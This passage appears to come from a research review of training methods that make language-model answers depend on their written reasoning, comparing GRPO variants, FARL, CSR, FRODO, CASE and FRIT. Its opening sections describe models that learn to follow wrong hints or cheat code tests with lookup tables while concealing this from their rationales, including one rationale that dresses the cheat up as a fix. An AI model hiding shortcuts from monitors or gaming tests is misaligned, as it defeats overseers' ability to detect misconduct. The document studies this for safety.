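The first test used multiplication and division problems with a hint such as "A Stanford professor guessed 42". The hint was right 75% of the time, so a model could get about 75% of the reward by repeating it. When Jia and colleagues trained Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, with ordinary GRPO, it increasingly followed wrong hints, but its rationales rarely contained the hinted number. All four variants made the number appear in the rationale much more often. With CoT Gradient, the model also solved substantially more problems when the hint was wrong, so that variant reduced reliance on the hint as well as making it visible in the rationale.

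The measure of exposure is loose because it counts a rationale as mentioning the hint whenever the rationale contains the hinted value. If the professor is right, a rationale that correctly works out 42 is counted even if it never refers to the hint. Better evidence comes from their test that changes the hint separately in the question and in the rationale. Under ordinary GRPO, the question came to dominate the rationale in its effect on the answer as training went on. With the update mask, the gradient mask or CoT Gradient, the rationale affected the answer at least about as much as the question did throughout training. FACT also improved on ordinary GRPO, but less consistently.

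For code repair, Gemma-3-4B received buggy programs along with some of the tests that the corrected program had to pass. The reward depended only on these visible tests, so the model could cheat by writing a lookup table that returns the expected output for each test input. With every method, the share of visible tests passed approached 100%, while the pass rate on hidden tests levelled off at around 32% and lookup tables became more common. The lookup table almost never appeared in the rationale under ordinary GRPO, and it appeared no more often with the gradient mask. It appeared there much more often with the update mask, FACT and CoT Gradient, most consistently with CoT Gradient. The pattern was the same when a language model served as judge and when the experiment was repeated with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model.

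In one example of visible cheating, the task was to check whether one grid of characters appears inside another. The ordinarily trained model wrote a rationale about comparing parts of the grid with a sliding window, then submitted a lookup table. The model trained with CoT Gradient wrote that the code did not handle an empty list, introduced "a corrected version", and put the lookup table in its rationale before submitting it. A monitor that reads the code in the second rationale would catch the cheating, although the surrounding prose presents the table as a fix.

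None of the variants rewards disclosure, so it isn't obvious why the table appears in the text. A possible reason is that the learning signal from the answer trains the activations at the rationale tokens to hold the information needed for the answer. Those activations also determine the next word of the rationale, so the information may tend to appear in the text. Jia and colleagues don't test this explanation, and nothing in the method guarantees it. The gradient mask's failure is loosely consistent with this explanation, because that variant leaves the rest of the learning signal unchanged, including the part that reaches the weights at the answer tokens.

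In their third test, Jia and colleagues checked whether the effect appears on a kind of hint that training never included. They trained Qwen2.5-7B without hints on DAPO-Math, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, then added wrong hints to 1,000 held-out problems. They compared only CoT Gradient with ordinary GRPO, because the two masks needed too much computation at this scale. As in code repair, CoT Gradient made the shortcut easier to see but no less frequent, with both models following the wrong hints about equally often. Among the answers that followed a hint, about 90% of the CoT Gradient model's rationales contained the hinted value, while the ordinary model's rationales revealed it less and less as training went on.

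This may be enough for someone who reads rationales to detect misconduct, but Jia and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't enough for someone who wants the model to ignore bad hints. The outcome fits the definition of the direct effect, which falls when a shortcut moves from the direct path into the rationale, even if the model takes the shortcut as often as before.

### Unlearning memorized answers

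The direct path may also run through the model's memory, where a question is tied to its answer without intermediate steps. In *Reasoning or Retrieval?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025; a different group from CASE's) tested this by planting false memories. They briefly fine-tuned a model to give a wrong answer to a question with no rationale, then let it reason about that question normally. If it gave the planted answer, the answer must have come from memory.

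One question asked which employee right most developed countries protect through regulations on occupational health, safety and the environment. The original model chose "healthy and safe working conditions". After the memory was planted, the model discussed the same four options at length and concluded that "work-life balance" fit best. The memory had shaped the rationale as well as the answer. This rationale can still determine the final answer, so a test that swaps it could show a high CIE. The shortcut acts before the model finishes writing the rationale, so a mask between question and answer would not remove it.

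Wang, Li and colleagues argue that memorized answers also interfere with reinforcement learning, because a correct answer from memory gets the same reward as one from reasoning. Their reward is 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and −0.5 for no answer. Suppose two of the eight outputs in a group reason their way to the correct answer, four recall it and two are wrong. Each of the six correct outputs gets an advantage of 0.58. If the four that recalled the answer had been wrong, the two that reasoned would each get 1.73. Recall thus weakens the signal for reasoning and also gets a positive advantage.

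Their method, FARL (Forgetting-Augmented Reinforcement Learning), adds an unlearning step after each GRPO update. Let d be the average change in the log-probability of the correct answer's tokens, given the question and no rationale, since the start of the current pass through the data. The unlearning loss is

L = −β · log σ(−d)

This is like DPO with the correct answer as the dispreferred output and no preferred output. It makes the model less likely to give that answer straight away, while GRPO continues to reward the same answer after a rationale. The pressure weakens as d falls, which limits the unlearning. The weight β is only 0.01, so the step is small.

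They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on 1,353 mathematics and logic questions. Two tests followed, using a planted memory and a misleading cue that pointed to different wrong answers. The cue was a sentence such as "A reliable expert suggests the answer is 'B'" at the end of the rationale. The table gives the share of answers that followed each:

| Training | Followed the cue in the rationale | Followed the planted memory |
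|---|---|---|
| None | 0.378 | 0.381 |
| SFT on answers without rationales | 0.392 | 0.311 |
| GRPO | 0.259 | 0.262 |
| FARL | 0.197 | 0.234 |

FARL reduced both, but ordinary GRPO accounts for about four fifths of the fall in the last column and two thirds of the fall in the other. The unlearning step added 2.8 points of resistance to planted memories, the result most relevant to its purpose. FARL was also slightly more accurate than GRPO.

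Wang, Li and colleagues treat a lower share in the first column as an improvement, whereas under the CIE, a model improves when it follows an altered rationale more often. The two criteria can be reconciled in principle, because a model that depends on its reasoning steps could rightly ignore an expert's opinion at the end of a sound argument. But a model that ignored its rationale entirely would also score zero in the first column, so the fall from 0.378 to 0.197 can't show that FARL made answers depend more on their rationales. Showing that would require testing the same models with counterfactual rationales that give reasons for a different answer.

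## Do the gains appear on tests the training did not use?

The main tests of FARL and at least one other method leave it unclear whether answers came to depend more on their rationales. A higher faithfulness score can mean that they did, or that the model learned to react to the particular alteration used in training. The table compares the alteration each method uses in training with the one in its main test, and lists tests of other kinds.

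| Method | Alteration in training | Headline test | Tests of another kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| PINTO | Rationale masked, or 30% of its tokens replaced at random | No alteration; a simulator predicts the answer (LAS) | Rationales written for a different question |
| SCOTT | Counterfactual rationale | No alteration; LAS | Half of the rationale's tokens replaced at random |
| FRODO | Counterfactual rationale | Counterfactual rationale (CIE) | LAS; removal tests in a later study by others |
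| CSR | Operators changed | Logical element changed (COS) | Unseen kinds of logical element; paraphrases; new datasets |
| CoSR | One step deleted | No alteration; average reward | None |
| FRIT | One step replaced by an unrelated fact | The same replacement | The same replacement with later steps left unchanged |
| Counterfactual simulation training | Cue removed from the question | The same removal | Unseen cues; newly written questions |
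| CASE | Counterfactual rationale; false cue added to the question; question removed | Average of four tests, including a counterfactual rationale | Counterfactual question; dots; shortened rationale |
| GRPO variants of Jia and colleagues | None; only the weight update changes | Whether the rationale shows the shortcut | Wrong hints, for a model that trained without hints |
| FARL | None; the model unlearns direct answers | Planted false memories | Misleading cue at the end of the rationale |

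The training and test alterations match most closely for CSR, which uses broken logic in both, and FRIT, which uses replaced steps in both. For CASE, they match on one of the four tests. Wang and colleagues used the same prompt and model, DeepSeek-V3.2, to write the counterfactual rationales for training and for the CIE test. The test questions are new to the trained model, though the rationales are written in a style it was trained on.

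A gain on the alteration used in training is weaker evidence that a method increased real dependence on the reasoning than a gain on an unseen alteration, because it is also likely if the model only learned to react to the training alteration. Suppose a reader thinks these two explanations are equally likely. If a gain on the training alteration has a 95% chance under real dependence and a 90% chance under a learned reaction, seeing it raises the reader's confidence in real dependence from 50% to 51%. If a gain on an unseen alteration has chances of 70% and 10%, seeing it raises that confidence from 50% to 88%. These numbers are invented, but the difference between the two cases is typical.

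FRIT's second test is weak evidence of transfer, since it also replaces one step at a time. Even so, Mistral-7B's gain on GSM8K shrank from 3.4 points to 1.3 when the later steps stayed in place. Swaroop and colleagues also trained on questions from all three benchmarks they tested on (GSM8K, SVAMP and StrategyQA), along with two others. Leaving one of the three out of training would have tested transfer with almost no extra work.

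### CSR on edits it had not seen

Akter and colleagues tested CSR on kinds of edits they had left out of training. For GSM8K, they trained on edits to the four arithmetic operators and tested on edits to comparisons or quantifiers such as "all" and "some". For HotpotQA, they trained on swapped names and tested on edits to words about time, such as "before" and "after", or words that state a cause. The table gives COS in percent, with the main results for comparison.

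| Data | Edit in the test | Seen in training? | Standard fine-tuning | CSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Arithmetic operators | Yes | 22.4 | 85.1 |
| GSM8K | Comparisons | No | 12.3 | 71.4 |
| GSM8K | Quantifiers | No | 8.7 | 64.2 |
| HotpotQA | Names | Yes | 25.1 | 84.6 |
| HotpotQA | Words about time | No | 15.6 | 76.8 |
| HotpotQA | Words that state a cause | No | 18.2 | 73.5 |

CSR's score fell by 8 to 21 points on the unseen edits. Scores after standard fine-tuning also fell, so CSR's lead hardly changed. It was 55 to 61 points on the unseen edits and about 60 to 63 on the headline tests. This is the best evidence that CSR teaches models to do more than react to wrong arithmetic signs.

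The experiment held out only the kind of word that was changed. The questions came from the same datasets, and every test still introduced one logical error into a sound rationale and counted any new answer as a success. A model could therefore pass all of these tests by answering from the question and changing its answer whenever it spots an error in the rationale, and CSR's objective doesn't rule this out.

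The CSR models don't seem to change their answers at random. The paraphrase results support this, and the share of correct HotpotQA answers that stayed the same after irrelevant additions also rose, from 71.4% to 91.8%. Akter and colleagues also report that "flip precision", presumably the share of changed answers that followed a meaningful edit, rose from 41.2% to 89.5%.

### FRODO on removal tests

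A method's designers choose its tests, so a re-test by another group is stronger evidence. Wang and colleagues retrained FRODO and two other fine-tuning methods, DUᶜ and FoCus, to compare them with CASE. DUᶜ, by Tanneru and colleagues, fine-tunes a model on rationales considered faithful. FoCus, by Lin, Sun and Weng, has the model extract the conditions stated in a problem and use them in its reasoning. Wang and colleagues applied every method to the same three models, using rationales from DeepSeek-V3.2, and tested the resulting models on 500 questions from each of four datasets.

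FRODO scored very well on the test that resembles its training, with a CIE near 0.98 in most of the twelve combinations of model and dataset. But untuned Llama-3.1-8B already had a CIE of 0.962 on ARC-Easy and 0.972 on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of school science questions, so there was little room for improvement. On LogiQA, FRODO's CIE with Llama was slightly below that of the untuned model (0.930 against 0.946). The large gains were on StrategyQA, where FRODO raised Llama's CIE from 0.612 to 0.994.

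The tests that remove text gave a different picture, as the results on ARC-Challenge show:

| Model | Training | CIE | CDE | Filler tokens | Early answering | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 0.972 | 0.324 | 0.136 | 0.087 | 0.297 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | FRODO | 0.988 | 0.086 | 0.480 | 0.235 | 0.565 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 0.904 | 0.382 | 0.470 | 0.047 | 0.332 |
| Qwen3-8B | FRODO | 0.986 | 0.466 | 0.074 | 0.032 | 0.188 |
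| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | None | 0.856 | 0.410 | 0.524 | 0.180 | 0.467 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | FRODO | 0.978 | 0.330 | 0.300 | 0.178 | 0.432 |

After FRODO training, Qwen3-8B followed counterfactual rationales more often, but its filler-token score, the share of answers that change when dots replace the rationale, fell from 47.0% to 7.4%. Llama's score rose from 13.6% to 48.0% on the same questions. Because the same method made one model depend more on its rationale and the other less, results from a single model are weak evidence about the method. On StrategyQA, FRODO lowered the score for all three models, and Qwen's fell from 92.6% to 29.0%.

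The fall from 0.470 to 0.074 probably overstates the change, since dots seem to disrupt untuned Qwen3-8B, as on ARC-Easy. Its early-answering score was already low before training (0.047) and fell only to 0.032. FRODO didn't make Qwen's answers depend on its rationale on either test.

On StrategyQA, none of FRODO, DUᶜ and FoCus had a higher combined score than the untuned model, for any of the three starting models.

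### How a model can follow a rationale it does not need

A simple model of a yes/no question shows why the scores can move in opposite directions. The question adds q to the log-odds of the original answer, and the rationale adds r. A counterfactual rationale adds −r instead, and a counterfactual question adds −q. If dots replace the rationale, only q remains. In this invented example, training raises r from 1 to 5 and leaves q at 2.

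| Input | Log-odds | Probability of the original answer before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question and rationale | q + r | 0.95 | 0.999 |
| Counterfactual rationale | q − r | 0.73 | 0.05 |
| Counterfactual question | −q + r | 0.27 | 0.95 |
| Dots instead of the rationale | q | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Before training, the model keeps its answer when the rationale changes and switches when the question changes. After training it does the reverse, so its CIE and CDE both go from the worst possible value to the best. The filler-token test gives the same result before and after training, because that result depends only on q. CIE and CDE show only whether the rationale or the question has more influence on the answer when the two conflict.

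Training on counterfactual pairs gives only a small incentive to weaken the direct path. With r at 5, the total loss on a pair falls only from 0.05 to 0.01 as q drops from 2 to 0. The training examples also teach the model the right answers, which can raise q. That would explain a fall in the filler-token score. CASE's training with its attention mask off also lowered Qwen3-8B's filler-token score on ARC-Challenge, from 0.470 to 0.072, almost exactly as FRODO did.

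Papers often call a rationale "necessary" without distinguishing between swapping it and removing it. Jia and colleagues define a rationale as necessary if perturbing it changes the answer, which covers both, but their measure, KL-Nec, covers only removal.

Basu and Chakraborty sorted 22 pairs of model and task by whether the rationale raised accuracy by more than 20 points and whether deleting single steps changed more than 20% of answers. Seven pairs met both criteria and nine met neither. In the other six, the rationale helped but single steps hardly mattered. No pair fell into the fourth category, where single steps matter but the rationale doesn't help. Basu and Chakraborty take this as support for their scheme, since steps that matter should imply a useful rationale. That reasoning works for deletion but not for swapping, where untuned Llama-3.1-8B on ARC-Easy would fall into the fourth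 category because it follows almost any rationale but hardly needs one.

### Transfer to new datasets

The gains may also be limited to the kind of question in the training set. When Akter and colleagues tested CSR models on datasets not used in training, COS was 17 to 21 points higher than after standard fine-tuning, about a third of the gain on the original datasets. Training on GSM8K raised COS on SVAMP, another set of arithmetic word problems, from 28.1% to 49.3%, far below the 85.1% on GSM8K itself. The gains from CSR thus seem to carry over to new kinds of edit much better than to new questions.

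Oddly, a model trained on HotpotQA had a higher COS on Natural Questions (41.2%) than a model trained on Natural Questions (34.9%). The set-ups may have differed, since the second model worked from retrieved passages, but the comparison suggests that COS values from separate experiments are not interchangeable.

Paul and colleagues also tested FRODO on an unseen dataset, but they measured only accuracy, so the result does not show whether faithfulness transfers. Wang and colleagues measured the transfer of faithfulness for four methods in two settings. They trained on ARC-Challenge and tested on OpenBookQA, another set of multiple-choice science questions, and they trained on StrategyQA and tested on ARC-Easy, which changes both the subject and the answer format. The table gives the combined scores, where R1-7B is the DeepSeek-R1 distillation.

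| Trained on, tested on | Model | Untuned | DUᶜ | FRODO | FoCus | CASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, OpenBookQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.366 | 0.330 | 0.589 | 0.370 | 0.631 |
| ARC-Challenge, OpenBookQA | Qwen3-8B | 0.455 | 0.278 | 0.233 | 0.392 | 0.641 |
| ARC-Challenge, OpenBookQA | R1-7B | 0.529 | 0.457 | 0.513 | 0.332 | 0.693 |
| StrategyQA, ARC-Easy | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.165 | 0.253 | 0.315 | 0.196 | 0.614 |
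| StrategyQA, ARC-Easy | Qwen3-8B | 0.279 | 0.147 | 0.228 | 0.288 | 0.626 |
| StrategyQA, ARC-Easy | R1-7B | 0.401 | 0.395 | 0.314 | 0.390 | 0.696 |
| Average | | 0.366 | 0.310 | 0.365 | 0.328 | 0.650 |

FRODO's average of 0.365 is almost the same as the untuned models' 0.366, but FRODO raised the score in both settings for Llama and lowered it in all four settings for the other two models. In the worst case, Qwen3-8B after training on StrategyQA, 90% of answers on ARC-Easy changed when only the question changed, compared with 40% for the untuned model. Its accuracy also fell sharply, so the model, which was trained on true/false questions, may simply have handled four options badly.

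The FoCus average appears to contain an arithmetic error. For R1-7B on OpenBookQA, the four separate scores give a combined score of 0.540, not the reported 0.332. Correcting this would raise the FoCus average from 0.328 to 0.363, still just below the untuned models' average.

Most of CASE's average of 0.650 probably comes from the attention mask rather than from transfer between datasets, since the mask raises two of the four scores without any training. In Wang and colleagues' own ablation on ARC-Easy, the untuned models scored 0.627, 0.580 and 0.647 with the mask alone. With the mask and training on StrategyQA, they scored 0.614, 0.626 and 0.696, an average gain of less than 0.03. A fairer comparison would have given FRODO, DUᶜ and FoCus the same mask.

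The combined score is a geometric mean, which amplifies this advantage. Raising one of four scores from 0.02 to 0.29 adds about 0.07 to an arithmetic mean, but it multiplies a geometric mean by 1.95, whatever the other three scores are. For Qwen3-8B trained and tested on ARC-Easy, CASE raised the combined score from 0.279 to 0.637. The early-answering score rose from 0.021 to 0.286, which would by itself have raised the combined score to 0.536. One very low score also pulls a geometric mean down sharply, so three scores of 0.9 and one of 0.01 give 0.29, compared with 0.68 for the arithmetic mean. A geometric mean is reasonable if a model has to pass every test to count as faithful, but the least reliable test can then dominate the comparison.

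Wang and colleagues ran the whole comparison themselves, with one random seed, and kept the original hyperparameters for the competing methods. FRODO's hyperparameters were developed on older models, so better settings might have helped it. The CASE results are therefore more useful for showing where FRODO's gains fail to appear than for ranking the methods.

### Judging a new claim

Someone who has to judge whether a new method worked can run five checks, comparing the model before and after training in each.

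1. *An alteration that training did not use.* Changing the type of word is a start, but a different form of alteration is better. If training broke operators, the test could supply complete arguments for a named wrong answer, written by another model with another prompt, and count only answers that match the argument. The gain over an ordinary fine-tuned baseline is more informative than the score itself, because baselines also do worse on harder tests.
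2. *A removal test.* Run the model with the rationale deleted as well as with dots, and count invalid answers separately. Kimi-K2.5 scored 0% on a two-way sentiment task with each of three direct prompts that Basu and Chakraborty tried, which suggests unusable outputs more than wrong guesses. If the method includes a mask, the untuned model needs the same mask.
3. *A control with nothing altered.* Report how many answers change when the model answers again with its own rationale in place, and how many change after a paraphrase.
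4. *A new dataset.* One dataset should resemble the training questions and another should differ in subject and answer format. The scores need to be faithfulness scores, and separate figures for each model matter because an average can hide gains and losses that cancel out, as it did for FRODO.
5. *An independent run.* Ideally, a group with no competing method repeats the training with several random seeds. With 500 questions per test, two scores near 0.5 must differ by about six points before the gap exceeds two standard errors, and variation between training runs comes on top of that. The repeat must also keep the method intact, unlike Basu and Chakraborty's trial of CSR with deleted steps.

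## What the training does to accuracy and what it costs to run

A model that follows its rationale closely is only as accurate as the rationales it follows. A simple model, for illustration only, shows when this helps. Suppose that a share d of the answers follows the rationale and the rest come straight from the question. The rationale supports the right answer a share r of the time, and the direct route finds it a share s of the time. Then

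accuracy = d · r + (1 − d) · s

Suppose a small model solves 40% of a set of arithmetic problems when it answers directly, while its rationales support the right answer on 80%. If training raises d from 0.5 to 0.9, accuracy rises from 60% to 76%. Now suppose another model answers 92% of a set of school science questions correctly without a rationale, but its rationales support the right answer on only 80%. The same increase in d lowers its accuracy from 86% to 81%.

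The formula mainly leaves out a model's ability to use the question to catch a bad rationale. It caps accuracy at the larger of r and s, but a model that checks its rationale can exceed both. GPT-4 caught bad rationales in this way when given Paul and colleagues' altered arithmetic. Suppose r is 0.8, s is 0.6, and the model detects half of its wrong rationales and answers those questions directly. If the direct route works equally well on those questions, accuracy is 0.8 + 0.2 · 0.5 · 0.6 = 0.86, compared with 0.80 for a model that has learned to follow every rationale. If the model also rejected one sound rationale in ten by mistake, it would lose about three of the six points it gained.

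The formula also holds r and s fixed, but fine-tuning changes both. Training on good rationales can teach a model to write better ones, and training on correct answers can improve the direct route.

### Accuracy before and after training

The table shows the main accuracy results in percent.

| Method | Model and data | Compared with | Before or baseline | With the method | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
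| FRODO | T5-3B, StrategyQA | SFT on rationales | 65.1 | 82.1 | Paul and colleagues |
| FRODO | LLaMA-2-7B, StrategyQA | SFT on rationales | 79.4 | 81.5 | Paul and colleagues |
| FRODO | Mistral-7B, StrategyQA | SFT on rationales | 78.2 | 81.9 | Paul and colleagues |
| FRODO | Llama-3.1-8B, ARC-Easy | Untuned model | 92.2 | 81.4 | Wang and colleagues |
| FRODO | Average of 12 settings | Untuned models | 70.3 | 70.4 | Wang and colleagues |
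| CASE | Average of 12 settings | Untuned models | 70.3 | 74.9 | Wang and colleagues |
| CSR | Llama-2-13B, GSM8K | Standard fine-tuning | 81.3 | 80.5 | Akter and colleagues |
| CSR | Llama-2-13B, HotpotQA | Standard fine-tuning | 78.1 | 77.2 | Akter and colleagues |
| CSR | Llama-2-13B, ProofWriter | Standard fine-tuning | 76.8 | 76.1 | Akter and colleagues |
| CSR | Llama-2-13B, PubMedQA | Standard fine-tuning | 70.8 | 70.1 | Akter and colleagues |
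| FRIT | Mistral-7B, GSM8K | Untrained model | 35.0 | 42.6 | Swaroop and colleagues |
| FRIT | Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | Untrained model | 91.4 | 96.0 | Swaroop and colleagues |

Jia and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B was as accurate with CoT Gradient as with ordinary GRPO throughout training, as measured on 1,000 held-out DAPO-Math problems without hints. In their hinted arithmetic task, where 75% of the hints were correct, accuracy levelled off near 75% with ordinary GRPO and most of the variants.

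These results range from a gain of 17 points to a loss of 11, and both extremes belong to FRODO.

### Why FRODO gains in one study and loses in another

Paul and colleagues found that FRODO was more accurate than SFT on rationales in all sixteen combinations of four models and four datasets. The gains run from 1.4 to 17.0 points and average 6.0, although Paul and colleagues claim an improvement of only 2 to 3 points in their introduction. The losses meant to make answers depend on the reasoning seem to have contributed. For the smallest model, T5-large, accuracy fell by an average of 3.1 points without the counterfactual loss, 2.8 without the margin loss, and about 1.8 without DPO.

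In Wang and colleagues' re-run, FRODO lowered accuracy in six of twelve settings and raised it in the other six. The 10.8-point loss on ARC-Easy is about five standard errors with 500 questions, which is too large to come from the choice of test questions. It could still come from chance variation in training, because the result is from a single training run.

The strength of the starting model probably explains much of the difference. T5-large got 57.6% of StrategyQA questions right after fine-tuning on answers alone and 63.6% after fine-tuning on rationales as well. Since rationales helped, training it to follow them more closely could plausibly help further. Llama-3.1-8B hardly needs rationales on ARC-Easy, where it would still get at least 88% of questions right if dots replaced them. Training such a model to follow its rationale means that any mistake in the rationale can make its answer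 wrong.

The re-run also used training rationales from DeepSeek-V3.2, which writes much better text than GPT-3. This should have helped FRODO, and the ordinary fine-tuned baseline DUᶜ did reach 93.6% on ARC-Easy. At test time, however, FRODO's own writing model supplies the rationale. If its answering model follows that rationale almost every time, FRODO's 81.4% accuracy implies that roughly one rationale in five was wrong. The answering model may instead have given wrong answers from good rationales. Giving it the rationales that DUᶜ wrote for the same questions would show which model caused the errors.

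Paul and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to filter their training data, and Wang and colleagues kept only rationales whose answer matched the dataset's. Such filters should raise r, but they also mean that no ordinary training example contains a mistaken rationale that the model should overrule. The model can learn from this that rationales are always reliable, but at test time it uses its own, which are much less reliable. The GPT-3.5 filter also complicates Paul and colleagues' comparison, because they mention it only in connection with FRODO. If the baselines were trained on unfiltered questions, some of FRODO's gain came from the data and not from the losses.

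In the re-run, the size of FRODO's effect on accuracy depends on the baseline. FRODO averages 70.4%, almost the same as the untuned models' 70.3%, but DUᶜ, which has no loss on counterfactual rationales, averages 74.5% and beats FRODO in nine of the twelve settings. On StrategyQA, FRODO raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 60.8% to 71.8%, but DUᶜ reached 69.8%, so ordinary fine-tuning can account for nine of the eleven points. FRODO's largest gain was on LogiQA, where it raised the DeepSeek-R1 distillation's accuracy from 26.0%, about the level of guessing among four options, to 41.6%. DUᶜ did slightly better there, at 43.2%.

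### CASE and the cost of hiding the question

Wang and colleagues state that CASE averages 74.88% accuracy, against 74.80% for the strongest baseline in each setting, chosen from four competitors that include the untuned model. Picking the best of four after the fact favors the baselines. The difference of 0.08 points amounts to 5 answers out of 6,000, and one of CASE's twelve results also benefited from selection. Its 76.6% for Llama on StrategyQA is the best of eleven results obtained by varying how much of the question was hidden. The other ten were between 71.2% and 75.4%, with no steady trend. Using the mean of the eleven, 73.5%, would lower CASE's average to 74.6%. Overall, CASE is therefore about as accurate as ordinary fine-tuning.

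On ARC-Challenge, Llama-3.1-8B scored 86.2% before training, 88.8% with CASE's training alone, 84.4% with only its mask, which hides the question, and 86.8% with both. Deleting the question outright after training gave 85.6%. The mask lowered accuracy by about two points with or without the training, and the training more than made up for the loss. On ARC-Easy, all the versions scored between 92.2% and 94.6%. Differences of two points are close to the sampling error for 500 questions, but the ARC-Challenge results fit the simple model, in which hiding the question keeps Llama from using it as a check.

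### CSR's small losses and its high baseline

CSR's accuracy is 0.7 to 0.9 points lower than standard fine-tuning's on the four main datasets and 0.4 points lower on Natural Questions, where it fell from 42.1% to 41.7%. Each drop is within the spread between three training seeds, which was 0.6 to 1.2 points on the main datasets. But accuracy fell on all five datasets, and a more compute-intensive version of CSR, which applies the training loss more fully, lost 1.2 points on GSM8K and 1.3 on HotpotQA. CSR therefore most likely does reduce accuracy slightly. It is 1.4 to 2.0 points less accurate than the most accurate competing method on each of the four main datasets.

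The high GSM8K baseline of 81.3% needs confirmation. On 300 GSM8K problems, Paul and colleagues measured 81.1% for GPT-4 and 70.1% for ChatGPT, both without worked examples in the prompt. Swaroop and colleagues measured 35.0% for Mistral-7B. These comparisons are rough, because fine-tuning on GSM8K's own training problems helps and prompting without examples can understate a model's ability. Still, it is surprising that a model with 13 billion parameters matches GPT-4 after three passes through a training set. Additional training data or lenient scoring might explain it. A replication of CSR should first check whether standard fine-tuning reaches 81%. The baseline also matters because CSR's extra loss applies only to rationales that the verifier accepts. That loss would apply less often to a model that solves half of the problems, so the 0.8-point drop in accuracy might not carry over.

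Akter and colleagues also tried self-consistency, which samples several rationales per question and takes the most common answer. It raised the standard model's accuracy from 81.3% to 84.1% and the CSR model's from 80.5% to 85.7%, so the CSR model went from 0.8 points behind to 1.6 points ahead. This might be expected if CSR's answers depend more on the sampled text, because a model that answers directly from the question tends to repeat the same answer whatever it writes, so voting changes little. If each rationale had an independent 80% chance of being right, a majority of three would be right 89.6% of the time. The actual gain is smaller because real samples share many of their mistakes, and generating several rationales per question takes more computation.

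Another accuracy claim is hard to reconcile with the others. When each model skips the 10% of questions on which it is least confident, the CSR model answers 89.3% of the remainder correctly and the standard model 82.1%. The CSR model is right on 80.5% of all GSM8K questions, so skipping 10% could raise its accuracy there to at most 89.4%, and only if every skipped answer was wrong. On HotpotQA, ProofWriter and PubMedQA, the maximum is below 89.3%. Either nearly all the skipped answers were wrong or the figure comes from a different set of questions.

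### FRIT's gains in accuracy

Swaroop and colleagues report higher accuracy in all six combinations of model and dataset, but only the two GSM8K gains are clearly larger than the noise, at 5.6 standard errors for Mistral-7B and 4.1 for Qwen3-8B. The other four gains are below two standard errors, including those on SVAMP, which were 0.2 points for Mistral and 0.5 for Qwen.

The researchers suggest that accuracy rises as a by-product of greater faithfulness, since the two members of each training pair end in the same answer. Qwen's results don't fit this, because its accuracy on GSM8K rose by 4.6 points while its share of important steps hardly changed. Mistral's results are also hard to explain this way. Before training, it solved 37.0% of the GSM8K problems without a rationale and 35.0% with one. In the simple model, r would then be no higher than s, and relying more on the rationale could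 not raise accuracy by 7.6 points. Something else must have improved, perhaps the rationales or the share of outputs with an answer in a form that could be scored.

The experiments lack an obvious control, a model trained on the same 1,440 prompts with ordinary SFT. The Mistral model is a base model without instruction training, so almost any fine-tuning on word problems might improve its accuracy. Some of the Qwen tests also seem to have been very small. Qwen's StrategyQA accuracy rose from 44.0% to 50.0% with a standard error of 7.5 points over four runs, which is the spread expected from about 11 questions per run.

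### Accuracy on unseen datasets

A model can also gain accuracy on its training dataset but lose accuracy on others. Paul and colleagues trained T5-3B on OpenBookQA or QASC and tested it on StrategyQA. The table gives accuracy in percent for these tests and for three of Wang and colleagues' transfer tests. For their tests, the column for SFT on rationales gives results for DUᶜ.

| Trained on, tested on | Model | Untuned | SFT on rationales | FRODO | CASE |
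|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA, StrategyQA | T5-3B | – | 67.6 | 69.4 | – |
| QASC, StrategyQA | T5-3B | – | 53.2 | 56.2 | – |
| ARC-Challenge, OpenBookQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 81.0 | 85.8 | 78.6 | 84.8 |
| ARC-Challenge, OpenBookQA | Qwen3-8B | 90.8 | 89.2 | 81.8 | 90.4 |
| StrategyQA, ARC-Easy | Llama-3.1-8B | 92.2 | 91.4 | 86.4 | 91.2 |

In Paul and colleagues' tests, FRODO gained 1.8 and 3.0 points over the baseline, far less than the 17.0 points it gained on StrategyQA when it was also trained on StrategyQA questions. If the test had about 500 questions, the two smaller gains could be due to chance, and accuracies of 53.2% and 56.2% are not far above guessing on yes/no questions. With the stronger models, FRODO scored 5.0 to 7.4 points below ordinary fine-tuning and 2.4 to 9.0 points below the untuned models. CASE scored within about a point of the untuned models or above them.

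Two of the figures look odd beside the earlier ones, because a model should normally do better on the dataset it trained on. T5-3B with SFT on rationales scored 67.6% on StrategyQA after training on OpenBookQA, but only 65.1% after training on StrategyQA itself. The 65.1% baseline looks low, which probably explains part of FRODO's 17-point gain. FRODO with Llama-3.1-8B scored 86.4% on ARC-Easy after training on yes/no questions, but 81.4% after training on ARC-Easy, so its 10.8-point loss may reflect one bad training run as well as the method. Training with more seeds would show how much of the loss comes from each.

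### Computing costs during training

CSR runs the model a second time on the altered rationale, which nearly doubles the training compute if done throughout training. On GSM8K, Akter and colleagues report 135 GPU-hours for standard fine-tuning and 259 for full CSR, an overhead they give as 92.5%. Their efficient version, which combines the narrower loss with a warm-start schedule, takes 147 GPU-hours, a reported overhead of 8.7%. The full version's COS on GSM8K was only about one point higher than the efficient version's. Peak memory was 42.3 GB for standard fine-tuning, 44.1 GB for efficient CSR and 52.6 GB for full CSR.

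The percentage overhead depends on the baseline, which looks slow. The reported 2.1 million token updates in 135 GPU-hours come to about four tokens per second on each A100 GPU, far below what one would expect from fine-tuning, though "token updates" may count only some of the tokens. If the baseline was inefficient, the 12 additional GPU-hours would be a much larger fraction of a well-tuned run. Teams planning to use CSR should also check whether the hours include training the editor model.

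Nearly all of FRIT's running time goes to preparing data. The three rounds took about 24 hours for Qwen3-8B and 10 hours for Mistral-7B on four GPUs, or 96 and 40 GPU-hours. Running DPO alone on the finished pairs takes 10 to 15 minutes on two GPUs, at most half a GPU-hour. Making one preference pair for Qwen took about four GPU-minutes, so 10,000 pairs would take about 667 GPU-hours at that rate.

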